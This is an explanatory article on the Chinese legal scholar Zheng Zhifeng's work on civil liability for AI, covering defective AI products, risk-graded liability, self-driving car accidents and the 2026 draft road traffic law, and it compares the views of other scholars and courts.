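# Zheng Zhifeng on liability for artificial intelligence, self-driving cars and Chinese AI legislation

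## Zheng Zhifeng's work and the Chinese liability rules it builds on

Zheng Zhifeng (郑志峰) is a Chinese legal scholar at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing. Zheng studies tort law, the branch of private law that determines when someone who causes harm must compensate the person harmed, and in particular how it should treat artificial intelligence. Typical problems are a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, a diagnostic program that misreads a scan and a chatbot that gives false information.

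China had no general AI statute when Zheng wrote the main works on these problems, and in June 2026 it was still preparing one. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on Chinese AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, describes China as committed to more research on such a law and to moving the drafting forward. For now, the general rules of the Civil Code and the Product Quality Law govern most questions of AI liability, and Zheng mostly proposes changes or additions to them.

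### Career and main writings

Self-driving cars came first. A 2017 Ministry of Justice grant for young researchers, on the challenges that such cars pose for private law, supported some of Zheng's early output. In 2019 Zheng was a lecturer in the university's School of Civil and Commercial Law and headed a centre for self-driving law within its AI law institute. By May 2024 Zheng was a professor at its Institute of Science and Technology Law. The main writings, with the question behind each, are these:

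- 2018: "Tort liability for traffic accidents involving self-driving cars", in the law journal *法学*. Who should pay when the car was driving itself? A later article on criminal law, *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* (2024), cites it on the user who switches on self-driving mode in fog or on ice after a warning not to, and who should answer for the crash.
- 2018 and 2019: a Chinese translation of a book on robots and the law by the American lawyer John Frank Weaver, followed by a journal excerpt, Weaver (2019), *人工智能机器人的法律责任* ("The legal liability of AI robots"). Can a machine itself be liable? The question and the answer are both Weaver's.
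- 2023: "General categories of AI legislation", in the journal *数字法治*. What is the "artificial intelligence" that a statute would regulate? Zheng separates the technology, its ingredients (algorithms, computing power and data) and its applications.
- May 2024: a short signed piece in a forum by eight scholars, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法* ("The AI Law"). What should an AI law settle itself, and what should it leave to other statutes?
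- 2024: Zheng (2024), *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* ("Updating the legislation on AI product liability"). How must the rules on defective products change when the product is an AI system?
- 2024: Zheng (2024), *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* ("Identifying the liable parties and designing the standard of liability for AI applications"). Who should pay for harm from AI in use, whether it is a product or a service, and does it matter whether they were careless?

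Zheng was also one of seven drafters of the Scholars' Draft of March 2024, an unofficial model for an AI law. Because the draft was a joint work, a clause in it is weak evidence of what Zheng alone would have written.

### Fault, presumed fault and no-fault liability

Zheng wrote the 2018 article under the Tort Liability Law of 2009, which had the same basic structure as the Civil Code that replaced it on 1 January 2021. Chinese tort law has three standards of liability, and the practical difference between them is who has to prove what.

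Fault liability is the default. Under the first paragraph of Article 1165, a person who through fault infringes another's civil rights or interests and causes harm is liable for it. For example, if a cyclist who is reading messages knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian has to prove the injury, that the collision caused it, and that the cyclist was careless. Without proof of carelessness, the claim fails even if the injury is severe.

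The second paragraph of the same article covers presumed fault: where a statute presumes fault, defendants are liable unless they prove that they were not at fault. For example, if a flowerpot falls from a balcony onto a passer-by, the occupier bears the burden of proof under the Code, because the occupier knows how the pot stood and who last moved it, and the passer-by has no way of knowing.

Article 1166 makes a person who causes harm liable regardless of fault if a statute provides for it. For example, the owner of a dog that bites a visitor is liable even after taking every sensible precaution, but can reduce or avoid liability by proving that the visitor caused the bite deliberately or through gross negligence. Under no-fault liability, victims must still prove harm and causation, and both can be hard to prove when the cause is software.

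A court needs a specific statutory provision before it can apply either of the two stricter standards. It cannot move a claim from fault to no-fault liability just because a machine looks dangerous. Much of Zheng's work is therefore addressed to the legislature. The article on application liability, for instance, proposes no-fault liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for low-risk AI, which would require legislation.

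All three standards can operate within one field. Liu (2025), in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨*, describes fault as the general rule in Chinese medical law, with presumed fault and no-fault liability as supplements. A patient who complains of a careless diagnosis must prove the carelessness. A hospital that has hidden or altered the records is presumed to be at fault under the Civil Code. If a defective implant caused the harm, the patient can claim without proving fault. Online services have a similar split. For AI systems that generate false information about people, Zhu (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, would presume fault where the defendant is a processor of personal information and otherwise require the victim to prove fault.

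### Product liability

Product liability is the most important example of no-fault liability for Zheng's work. Article 1202 of the Civil Code makes a producer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. If the handle of a new electric kettle snaps and boiling water scalds the person holding it, that person has to show that the kettle had a defect and that the defect caused the burn, but not that anyone at the factory was careless.

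The next four articles deal with the other people around the kettle and with time:

- Under Article 1203 the victim may claim from the producer or from the shop, whichever is easier to reach. If the shop pays for a defect that the producer caused, it can recover the money from the producer, and the reverse holds where the shop's fault created the defect.
- Article 1204 extends the same idea to third parties. If a haulier cracked the handle in transit, the producer or shop that has compensated the victim can recover from the haulier.
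- Article 1205 applies where a defect endangers people or property. Those at risk can demand that the producer or seller remove the danger.
- Article 1206 covers defects that come to light after sale. The producer and the seller must then stop selling, issue warnings or recall the product, and they are liable for any additional harm if they act late or ineffectively.

The Civil Code does not define "defect". Article 46 of the Product Quality Law, in the 2018 version in force when Zheng wrote the 2024 articles, defines it as an unreasonable danger to people or to other property. A product is also defective if it fails to meet a national or industry standard that exists to protect health and safety. Lawyers can dispute whether a kettle that meets every standard but still scalds people is defective, and this kind of dispute is likely to arise more often with AI, where technical standards are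 new or missing. American law, as Weaver summarises it, has separate categories for faulty manufacture, faulty design and inadequate warnings. Article 46 has no such division, so a Chinese court has to treat all three as forms of unreasonable danger.

Article 41 of the same law gives the producer three defences, each of which the producer must prove. The first is that it never put the product into circulation, for example because a thief took a prototype from the laboratory. The second, the later-defect defence, is that the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation. This protects the kettle maker if a repair shop weakened the handle a year after the sale. The third, the development-risk defence, is that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, for example if a coating turns out to be toxic but no test could then detect it.

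These rules can overlap in a single accident. Shen (2024), in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）*, a Japanese-language study of Chinese law on car accidents, distinguishes between crashes involving a car without defects, crashes involving a defective car, and crashes in which a defect and a driver's negligence combine. The first kind concerns the liability of drivers, owners and managers of the vehicle, while a defect also raises the question of the manufacturer's liability. Compulsory insurance applies in addition to both forms of liability.

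### Where AI strains the rules

Many AI accidents raise no special legal difficulty. One of Weaver's examples is an AI-run snowplough with no warning in its manual that the engine stalls below a certain temperature. The legal problem is the inadequate warning, regardless of whether AI runs the machine.

The first difficulty is that many firms can contribute to one AI system, while the Civil Code's product rules assume a short chain of producer, seller and perhaps a haulier. Cheng Ying, a researcher at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology who also wrote for the 2024 forum, describes a chain that starts with suppliers of data and basic tools, continues through companies that process text, images, sound and video, and ends with platforms, service firms and consumers. Cheng objects that lawmakers tend to place liability on the service provider, which often has little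 control over the underlying model. A small company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model, for example, cannot inspect or correct that model's training. Cheng would have the law divide responsibility between the maker of a foundation model, a large general model on which others build, and the firms that build on it. This may be fairer to the small company, but it could leave an injured customer working out which of several firms to sue, a problem that buyers of ordinary products avoid under Article 1203.

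AI systems also change after sale, through updates and sometimes through their own learning. Suppose a carmaker sells a car and later sends it new software that makes it brake too late. Read literally, Article 41 would give the carmaker its later-defect defence, because the car had no defect when it entered circulation. A court could treat the update as a separate product that entered circulation later, but it would then have to accept that software can be a product. Zheng's product liability article argues that a product need not be tangible and that the later-defect defence must take account of updates and self-learning.

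Change over time also makes fault liability harder to apply. Chinese courts judge doctors against the standard of medical care at the time of treatment. Zhang (2026), in *诊断辅助人工智能应用情境下医疗损害责任认定*, argues that diagnostic AI is hard to assess by that standard because it makes its own judgments, is opaque and keeps changing.

A language model's errors are also hard to trace to their source. A laboratory can examine a broken handle, but a false sentence from a model may result partly from the training data, the model's design, the provider's settings and the user's own question, and the victim usually has access only to the question. Zhu singles out causation as especially hard to prove in cases about generated falsehoods. No-fault liability does not solve this problem, because it relieves the victim only of proving carelessness.

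Song and Wang (2026), in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, report a recent Chinese case in which a Mr Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions in early 2025 and received inaccurate information about a campus. Liang tried to correct it during the conversation, but the chatbot kept stating that its answer was accurate. He sued the provider and lost. The inaccuracy was apparently easy to establish, but an error by a machine is not by itself a legal ground for compensation.

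### Weaver's proposal to make the machine liable

Weaver, who practises law in New Hampshire, starts with a case in which the ordinary rules seem to leave nobody to sue. An AI demolition machine removes a beam that the building plans show as non-load-bearing. The ground has since shifted and the beam now bears load, which nobody could have known, and the building collapses into the street. The foreman supervised properly, and the machine had no defect and worked as its makers intended.

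Weaver considers whether an AI's owner, its manufacturer or the AI itself should pay for the harm it causes. Making owners pay is simple, but they have usually done nothing wrong, and the risk would discourage people from buying the technology. Making manufacturers pay would discourage them from developing machines that cost them money even when they work well. Weaver therefore proposes to make the AI liable for its own torts by giving it legal personality, which companies already have and which would allow it to hold rights and duties. The money would come from compulsory insurance for each machine or from an industry-wide reserve fund, which a surcharge on the sale price could finance. Victims would have to prove only that the AI harmed them. In return they would accept lower compensation, much as injured workers do under American workers' compensation schemes.

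Nearly everything this scheme achieves comes from the fund. Owners and manufacturers still finance it, as Weaver acknowledges, but they can know the cost in advance. A legislature could set up the same no-fault fund without declaring the machine a person. The gap is also probably not unique to AI, because a human operator who removed the beam relying on the same plans would have been no more careless than the machine.

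Chinese scholars were debating legal personality for AI at the time of the translation. Shi (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, saw no objection to it in principle and suggested that compulsory insurance money could serve as the machine's own assets, much as registered capital does for a company. But Shi saw no urgency while existing law could still solve the problems AI raised.

None of this shows Zheng's own view, since a translator may disagree with the author. In the 2024 article on application liability, Zheng considers which of the developers, providers and users of AI should pay.

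## Liability for defective AI products and for harm from using AI

Zheng published two articles on liability for AI accidents in 2024. The first adapts the existing product liability rules to defective AI products. Product liability would not have helped the victims of Weaver's demolition machine, because the machine had no defect. The other article proposes "application liability" for harm from using AI, which could apply even when a machine worked as its makers intended.

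### What counts as an AI product

Zheng does not require a product to be tangible, so downloaded software can be a product, like software inside a machine. Zheng also thinks the information an AI system outputs may sometimes be a product.

Whether AI output counts as a product or a service can affect what an injured person must prove. Suppose a program generates drawings for a scaffold, a builder follows them, and the scaffold collapses. If the drawings are a product, an injured worker can claim from their producer without proving carelessness. If they are part of a service, the worker must rely on fault liability. Zheng would distinguish products from services type by type instead of using one test for all AI, but how the scaffold drawings would be classified remains open.

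In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinions on hearing AI disputes according to law"), 24 articles of guidance for courts that apply existing statutes to AI. Sun Haoliang (2026) explains in *规则转译* that the Opinions place AI products with a physical body, such as self-driving cars, under product liability. Sun contrasts them with generative AI, which mainly produces digital information and does no direct bodily harm. That is narrower than Zheng's view, and the contrast is a little too simple, because information can injure people once somebody acts on it, as the scaffold drawings show.

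### Defect and causation

Existing law tests for a defect by safety standards and by unreasonable danger, and Zheng would update both tests. Zheng wants the bodies that write the standards to take account of the new safety needs of AI products. Courts had few such standards to apply in 2020. Huang Chenchen (2020), in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任*, a study of producers' criminal liability, found that China had not yet formed a system of safety standards for AI products.

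Zheng says a court deciding whether an AI product is unreasonably dangerous should weigh the product's description, the influence of other products, self-learning and upgrades. A robot lawnmower may be safe when it leaves the factory but become dangerous through what it learns, or after its owner connects it to another company's sensor. The Supreme People's Court has since taken a similar approach. According to Sun's summary of the Opinions, judges should consider an AI product's nature and use, its capacity for self-learning and how far the user controls it. Sun's list, which is not exhaustive, does not mention upgrades.

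For causation, Zheng distinguishes assistive AI, which supports a human decision, from substitutive AI, which replaces the human. If a crane's warning system misses an obstacle and the operator, who could see it, swings the load anyway, the operator's decision comes between the software and the injury. If the crane runs itself, there is no such decision. Zheng would have courts ask whether the user's conduct, or the AI's own autonomous behaviour, displaces the defect as the legal cause of the harm. The second possibility matters because a producer might otherwise argue that the machine's own "decision" broke the chain of causation.

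Zheng would also introduce a presumption of causation, to ease the burden of proof that victims still bear under no-fault liability. How much this would help them depends on what they must prove before the presumption applies, which remains open. A presumption that applies only after the victim proves a defect helps much less than one that applies when an AI machine and an injured person are found in the same place.

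An earlier proposal by Ning and Li (2020), in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, goes further on this point. They would reverse the burden of proof for design defects, so that the defendant has to show that the design was sound. They would also add the designer of an AI system to those liable for it without fault. For a victim with no access to the code, reversing the burden of proving a defect would probably help more than a presumption of causation, because a product liability claim requires a defect.

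### The producer's defences

The later-defect defence, which Zheng would adapt to upgrades and self-learning, made sense for goods that left the producer's control when sold. Huang points out that producers of AI products keep direct control over them through servers and networks, and argues that they therefore have a duty to disable or repair dangerous products remotely. Huang is writing about criminal law, but the point also supports Zheng's argument, because it seems that a producer that can still change a product should be responsible for the changes.

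The development-risk defence raises the harder policy question of who should bear a loss that nobody could have foreseen. Hu Yuancong (2020), in *人工智能产品发展风险抗辩制度的理论冲突与平衡协调*, considers it essential to establish such a defence for AI products, in a form that encourages the industry while still restraining it. The case for the defence is that firms cannot set a price on dangers they cannot discover. The case against it is that a producer can spread the loss over all its customers, while the injured person usually cannot spread it.

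Zheng would keep the defence but limit it. One limit depends on the risk of the AI system, though how much of the defence would remain at each level of risk is open. Another is a duty to keep monitoring the product after release, so that a producer who could not have known of a danger in January cannot rely on that ignorance in June if accidents have been reported since.

Zheng sees no need for a separate defence for open-source AI, whose code anyone may use and modify. But according to People's Court Daily (2026), in *以人为本智能向善*, the Supreme People's Court allows courts to find a developer not liable if it supplied code modules free of charge as open source and publicly explained their functions and security risks. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told CCTV News (2026), in *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, that this is justified because such developers charge nothing and cannot control what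 others do with their code.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Court's rule appears in the part of the Opinions on intellectual property, so it may not apply to physical injuries. Shen Weixing's reasons also apply only to the author of the free module, not to a manufacturer that builds the module into a machine and sells it. An injured person would normally sue that manufacturer. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, comments favourably on the Opinions in general but finds the limits of the exemption too vague to apply easily.

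### Who should answer for AI in use

For application liability, Zheng adopts the division into developer, provider and user, and argues that the developer should not be the first party held liable. Zheng supports this with three principles: relief for the victim, a "one-stop" claim, and risk.

The victim of an accident can usually identify the business that ran the AI system, but may never have heard of the company that trained the model inside it. Suing only the business that ran the system is quicker than suing every firm in the supply chain. That business also decides where the system operates and around whom, which greatly affects how dangerous it is.

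Zheng's position conflicts with Cheng Ying's objection to placing liability on service providers. Zheng's principles put the victim's convenience first. That need not be unfair to providers if they can recover the money from the developer who was responsible, but they still bear the cost of that second dispute, and the loss if the developer is insolvent or abroad. Ning and Li would place more of the burden on designers by making them liable without fault.

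In Zheng's scheme, whether the provider or the user should be the first defendant depends on whether the AI is a product or a service. That distinction is difficult to draw, and it also matters for the rules on defects.

### Three levels of risk

Zheng argues that a uniform standard of liability would be inflexible, so the law should sort AI systems by risk and apply no-fault liability to high-risk systems, presumed fault to limited-risk systems and fault liability to low-risk systems. Zheng gives three reasons for no-fault liability for high-risk systems: it compensates victims fully, distributes the risks of the technology fairly, and avoids contradictions within the system of liability.

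Zheng includes the two lower levels to keep the strictness of liability proportionate to the danger. Zheng adds that sorting by risk is consistent with the general principles of tort law and extends the graded regulation of AI to compensation.

The least obvious of the three reasons for no-fault liability is that it could remove contradictions, such as the one between the rules for products and services. The producer of a defective AI machine is already liable without fault, but if a firm offered the same dangerous function as an online service, its victims would have to prove carelessness, even for identical injuries. No-fault liability for both would remove this difference, at least for high-risk systems.

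Strict product liability would still apply at the lower risk levels. An AI toy may be low-risk, but its producer is liable without fault if a defect injures a child. The three levels therefore change rather little for harm from defective products. They matter most for services, machines without a provable defect, and businesses that use AI made by others.

The Supreme People's Court has not adopted the levels, and could hardly have done so, because stricter standards need a statute. Article 3 of the Opinions applies fault liability wherever no statute provides otherwise. Courts weigh risk only as one factor in judging fault, alongside the setting, the degree of autonomy, transparency and the precautions that were technically possible. The drafters wanted different standards in different AI settings, as People's Court Daily (2026) reports in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, but they took the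 differences from the Civil Code. Shen Weixing argues that the fault rule protects innovation, since a firm that has done nothing wrong need not pay. Fang thinks the standard for finding fault still needs to be more workable.

### A delivery robot after a software update

A hypothetical case shows what the two proposals would change. A delivery company buys a pavement robot from a manufacturer. Another firm developed the robot's vision model. One night the manufacturer installs a software update, and the next morning the robot fails to stop for a pedestrian and breaks her leg. Her medical bills and lost wages come to 200,000 yuan, and she did not contribute to the accident.

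Her first claim is against the manufacturer for a defective product. Under current law she must prove her loss, a defect and the causal link between them. The best evidence would be a test of the old and new software on the robot's recording of the accident. If the old version stops in time and the new one does not, a court has good grounds to find an unreasonable danger. But the manufacturer holds both versions and the recording. *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (Cheng Zijiao, 2026) describes a rule in the Opinions that helps here. If a party withholds documents or data without good reason, the court may accept the other side's assertion that the evidence would have hurt the party withholding it.

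Zheng's changes would make the causal link easier to prove. The robot is substitutive AI because nobody was steering it, so the manufacturer cannot point to a driver's decision. Under a presumption of causation, the manufacturer would have to show that something other than the update caused the accident, such as vandals covering the camera.

The manufacturer has most to gain from the later-defect defence. As with the carmaker's update, a literal reading of Article 41 would protect it unless the court treats the update as a separate product. Under Zheng's approach, which takes updates into account, the manufacturer could hardly escape liability by blaming its own update. The defence might still succeed if the delivery company had installed unauthorised software from elsewhere. If the robot had learned on the company's busy routes to brake later, both would have contributed to the change, since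 the manufacturer designed it to learn and the company chose what it learned from. Zheng would have the court consider this self-learning, but the outcome is open.

The development-risk defence looks weak, because a replay test before release would have exposed the fault. If no test could have exposed it, Zheng's duty of observation would add little, because the accident happened the next morning and there were no earlier reports to observe. The pedestrian would then depend on the other limit, which varies with the level of risk.

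Her second claim would be for application liability. The developer of the vision model would not be the first party liable. The delivery company is the natural user and the manufacturer may count as the provider, but it is unclear which of them should be liable first for a robot of this kind. The robot's level of risk is also unclear.

| Claim | What the pedestrian must prove | How the defendant might avoid paying |
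|---|---|---|
| Product liability, current law | Loss, defect, causation | By proving a statutory defence, possibly the later-defect defence |
| Product liability with Zheng's changes | Loss and defect, with help from a presumption on causation | By rebutting the presumption or proving a narrower defence |
| Application liability, high-risk | Loss and causation | Proof of care does not help |
| Application liability, limited-risk | Loss and causation | By proving that it was not at fault |
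| Application liability, low-risk | Loss, causation and fault | It need prove nothing if she cannot show fault |

Suppose the delivery company is the defendant and could not have known about the faulty update. At the high level of liability, it pays 200,000 yuan anyway. At the limited level, it pays nothing if it can prove that it checked and supervised the robot properly, but it pays the full sum if it kept no records and cannot prove this. At the low level, the pedestrian must prove that the company was careless, so without those records she recovers nothing from it.

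Under current law, a claim against the delivery company would follow the fault rule in Article 3 of the Opinions unless a special statute applies, possibly traffic law. According to *自动驾驶将正式入法* (Yicai, 2026), a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law defines an automated car as one that takes over the entire driving task from the driver. It is unclear whether a pavement robot would count as a car.

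### Xu Rongling's objection

The sharpest criticism of risk levels in tort law comes from Xu Rongling, of an internet law institute in Hangzhou, in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* (December 2025). In the abstract and introduction, Xu criticizes a general trend, including several experts' drafts of a Chinese AI law that lean towards the European Union's system of risk levels, and does not name Zheng. But one of Xu's examples is strict liability for high-risk AI, which Zheng proposes.

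Xu argues that the EU designed its risk levels for administrative law, through which public authorities supervise activities in advance. Tort law instead protects particular rights of particular people, and Xu thinks its standards of liability should depend on which interests are being protected. In Xu's view, putting the technology's risk above the differences between those interests confuses the two fields and makes it unclear who is liable for what.

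Xu also doubts that private claims can control the risks of AI, because the damage may be severe, the wrongdoer may well escape a lawsuit, and information is expensive to obtain. Xu would therefore rely mainly on administrative law to control risks to the public interest and, where necessary, add a general clause to tort law to deal with new risks in a limited way.

Suppose a regulator classes programs that screen job applicants as high-risk because they may discriminate against thousands of people, and classes the delivery robot as limited-risk. If liability follows the same list, an applicant who loses an interview can claim regardless of fault, but the company that ran the robot can avoid compensating someone for a broken leg by proving that it took care. Most people would expect the law to protect the injured person at least as strongly as the applicant. Liability could also change whenever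 the regulator revised its list for reasons unrelated to compensation.

Zheng's article appeared more than a year before Xu's, but it partly answers Xu's argument. Zheng holds that sorting by risk is consistent with the general principles of tort law. The Civil Code offers good support for this, since it already imposes no-fault liability on especially dangerous activities such as running a nuclear plant, so danger is an accepted reason for stricter liability in China. Zheng's point about full compensation also answers part of Xu's argument about lawsuits. The fact that many AI harms never reach a court is a reason to regulate AI as well as imposing liability, but it is hardly a reason to make the pedestrian's claim harder to win once she has found a defendant and sued.

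Zheng's other argument, that the risk levels extend graded regulation to liability, is more open to challenge because Xu rejects that extension. A legislature could avoid most of the difficulty by drawing up a separate list for liability, based on the danger to life, health and property. The hiring program could then be high-risk for the regulator and low-risk in a claim for damages. This would keep Zheng's danger-based scale while respecting the difference Xu sees between physical injury and a missed job interview. It is unclear whether either of them would accept this.

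### The Product Quality Law in 2026

Zheng's product liability article also proposes that China start drafting an AI law and revising the Product Quality Law at the same time, so that the rules on the safety of AI products match the rules on liability for them. If the AI law came first, it might require a manufacturer to monitor its robots after sale while an unrevised Article 41 still excused the manufacturer from liability for defects that arose after sale.

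So far the legislature has not followed this plan. The 2026 legislative plan of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, as amended on 20 April 2026, does not include a revision of the Product Quality Law among its 15 bills for continued review, its 19 bills for first review or its projects in preparation. Those projects do include legislation on the healthy development of AI, but only as a subject for research and drafting, with no date for review. The legislative plan allows for additional bills, and the government may be working on a revision that is not listed there.

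## Self-driving car accidents and errors by diagnostic AI

Zheng has also written on driving and medical diagnosis, two fields in which machines take over work that the law expects a person to do. Both already have special liability rules, but these rules judge the conduct of a driver or a doctor, and it is not obvious how to apply them when software made the decision.

Weaver, whose book Zheng translated, believes people should have to supervise an AI whose main purpose is to improve their work, but not one whose main purpose is convenience. A doctor would then have to check a diagnostic program, while the owner of a self-driving car could presumably read a book on the way home. Chinese rules do not yet give drivers that much freedom.

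### The ordinary accident rules

China's 2021 technical standard sorts cars into six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human drives and the car only assists. At level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as a dry motorway, but the driver must respond when it requests a takeover. At level 4, nobody needs to respond, even if the system cannot continue. At level 5, the system is not limited to set conditions.

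For an ordinary car, compensation follows Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which Shen Jianbo sets out in detail. Compulsory insurance pays first, up to a limit. In a crash between two motor vehicles, the fault rule applies to the remainder. If a motor vehicle hits a cyclist or pedestrian who was not at fault, the vehicle's side pays the whole remainder. It pays less if the victim was partly at fault, at most 10% if the vehicle's side was not at fault, and nothing if the victim caused the collision deliberately.

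In practice, the police settle much of this by issuing a certificate that assigns each party full, main, equal or secondary responsibility, corresponding to 100%, 70%, 50% or 30% of the damages. Judges usually follow the certificate but may depart from it. In a case from Guangxi, the police split responsibility equally between a motorcyclist who had failed to slow down and a student who had crossed the road outside the pedestrian crossing. Two courts instead placed the main responsibility on the motorcyclist, because motor vehicles are in the stronger position.

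Courts and most scholars read the rule for cyclists and pedestrians as no-fault liability. Shen Jianbo lists Zheng's 2021 article on self-driving accidents and the Civil Code, in the journal *东方法学*, among the works that favour presumed fault instead. The choice probably matters less than it seems, since the statute's 10% limit applies on either reading. It is harder to say what "not at fault" means when software was driving. If neither the cyclist nor any human on the vehicle's side was careless, the cyclist is owed full compensation under one clause of Article 76 but at most 10% under another. The order of the clauses suggests that the limit is meant for crashes the cyclist caused, though a carmaker would surely dispute that.

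Article 1209 of the Civil Code adds a rule for cars driven by someone other than the owner. The driver pays, and the owner pays only for their own fault, such as lending the car to someone who is drunk.

### When the user is to blame

Wei Chao, who writes about criminal law and fully automated cars, cites Zheng's 2018 article for the view that users who switch on self-driving mode in fog or on ice despite a warning should be held responsible if they crash. Wei would also blame users who ignore a maintenance alert and then crash because of worn brakes or a dirty camera. Otherwise, Wei thinks users may trust the manufacturer's promise that the car obeys traffic law and do not need to supervise the car. On this approach, users are liable for decisions such as when to switch the system on, but not for the driving itself.

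A national draft from August 2026 would complicate Zheng's example. Article 96 of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)* would require manufacturers and importers to ensure that nobody can activate the self-driving function outside the conditions it was designed for. If those conditions exclude thick fog and the car still lets the user switch the function on, the manufacturer would also have broken a duty. The user's decision would still be careless, but it would be hard to call that decision the only cause.

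### A late takeover

Suppose a level 3 car is driving itself through Shenzhen when it reaches roadworks it cannot handle. An alarm gives the driver ten seconds to take over, but he is watching a film and takes the wheel after fourteen. By then the car has hit a cyclist who was riding correctly. Compulsory insurance pays up to its limit, which leaves 100,000 yuan of her loss uncovered.

Her simplest claim is against the driver. Under Shenzhen's local rules, as Law.asia's *China's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* summarises them, a level 3 driver must respond immediately to a takeover request, and pays if the vehicle is at fault in an accident. He responded late and she did nothing wrong, so he owes her 100,000 yuan, and she does not have to prove anything about the software. According to China Justice Observer, the driver can then recover the money from the producer or seller if a defect caused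 the accident.

If the alarm was too quiet, or the car should have braked when nobody responded, the crash would have two causes. Shen Jianbo describes a case from Zhejiang that shows how a court might divide the loss. The rider of an electric bicycle hit a pedestrian. The bicycle was so heavy and fast that it legally counted as a motorcycle, although its manual said otherwise. The police held the rider fully responsible, but the court found defects in the bicycle's design and warnings, so it made the rider pay 80% and the producer 20%. Shen concludes that victims in such cases may sue either party or both together.

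The same split would cost the driver 80,000 yuan and the carmaker 20,000. The carmaker should arguably pay a larger share, because its system fully controlled the car until the alarm. Under Zheng's 2024 causation test, it would be odd to treat the driver's late response as the legal cause instead of the defect, since anyone who designs a car around takeover requests knows that some drivers will be slow.

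Shen Jianbo finds that Shenzhen's lawmakers did not explain well enough why a level 3 driver should pay when the system was driving. The best justification is probably the cyclist's convenience, because the driver is easy to find and his lateness easy to prove. But this works for the driver only if he can recover the carmaker's share in practice, which requires him to prove a defect in software he has never seen.

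### The same crash without a driver

Suppose the car is a level 4 taxi with nobody at the wheel, and it hits the cyclist because its system misjudges the roadworks. There is then no driver to hold liable under Article 1209. The owner is liable only if it was at fault, and a company that maintained its taxi properly may not have been. The cyclist could still sue for a defective product, but she would have to prove the defect, so she could end up worse off than if a careless human driver had hit her.

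Local rules differ on this. In Shenzhen the owner or manager of a driverless car pays. Summaries differ on whether this covers level 4. According to Law.asia it does, but according to China Justice Observer level 4 cars must have drivers and only level 5 cars can go without. In Shen Jianbo's translation of the Shenzhen rules, liability under Article 53 depends only on whether there is a driver, which would cover the empty taxi. However, the lawmakers' explanation refers to "fully automated" cars, which supports the narrower view.

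Shanghai's rule is clearer. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that if the car was in autonomous mode, the company operating it must compensate the victim first and may then recover the money from the manufacturer or others responsible. This resembles the "one-stop" claim that Zheng proposed for AI in general in 2024.

A comparison of local rules, *地方法规自动驾驶汽车交通事故责任规则比较研究* (2025), finds that most places have only general provisions. It supports applying the ordinary traffic rules to the human if the system was off and, in principle, product liability if it was on, though it argues that the product liability rules need additions. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions of September 2026 also put self-driving cars under product liability. Product liability is a sensible way to decide who bears the loss in the end, but without a rule like Shanghai's, the cyclist still has to prove a defect before anyone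 pays her.

In a 2024 article on application liability, Zheng proposes no-fault liability for high-risk AI, which would spare the claimant this if the law classed self-driving cars as high-risk. No-fault liability is stricter than the presumed fault of the 2021 article. The two need not conflict, because the later proposal is for a future AI law, but a legislature would have to decide which standard governs a self-driving taxi.

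### The 2026 draft traffic law

The national draft had its first reading on 25 August 2026, and MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 26 September. The draft's definition of a self-driving vehicle seems to include level 3, because it requires the system to do all the driving only under the conditions it was designed for. A car with only driver assistance still counts as an ordinary car.

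Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) correctly describes the draft as making carmakers or importers legally responsible for traffic violations by cars that are driving themselves. Compensation for injured people is a separate question. Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer deals with the violation unless it proves that the self-driving function had nothing to do with it. Compensation comes under Article 91, which repeats the existing scheme, including the 10% limit, and does not specify who the vehicle's "side" is when software drives. Article 93 leaves defective vehicles to the existing law. If the taxi ran a red light, the carmaker could therefore have to deal with the police while the cyclist still did not know whom to sue.

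Zheng Fei, a different scholar who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone in *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* that they do not fully settle civil compensation or product liability. The draft also leaves open the handover between system and human, so it would not resolve the case of the driver who takes over late. Zheng Fei also warned that carmakers could deactivate or tamper with a system to avoid liability. This is a serious weakness in any rule that depends on whether the system was active. If the system switches itself off one second before a crash, a court should look at the seconds before that.

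The cyclist may gain more from the provisions on evidence. Articles 98 and 100 let the police retrieve the car's data and require manufacturers to supply it. Courts usually follow the police certificate, so better data for the police could help her even though the draft does not give her access to the data. Article 99 extends compulsory insurance to self-driving vehicles and leaves the details to the government. Article 103 leaves "functional unmanned vehicles", which probably include delivery robots, to separate rules.

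A mandatory safety standard for level 3 and 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 5)* (2026) reports that such a system must be at least as safe as a qualified human driver. A car that fails the standard will be defective under Article 46 of the Product Quality Law. A case about fireworks suggests that a car may still be defective even if it passes. The courts found an unreasonable danger in a firework that flew sideways and blinded a man in one eye, although the producer had inspection reports showing that its fireworks met the official standards.

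The Scholars' Draft of 2024 says little about accidents. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 75 requires users to master the self-driving functions and follow the manual. Developers and providers must ensure safety and must not discriminate unreasonably between other road users when the car is in danger. Wei Chao illustrates the risk of unequal treatment with research in which AI vehicle systems detected people with darker skin 5% less often. Wei would in principle keep self-driving cars off the road until manufacturers have eliminated such bias.

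### Medical fault and defective medical products

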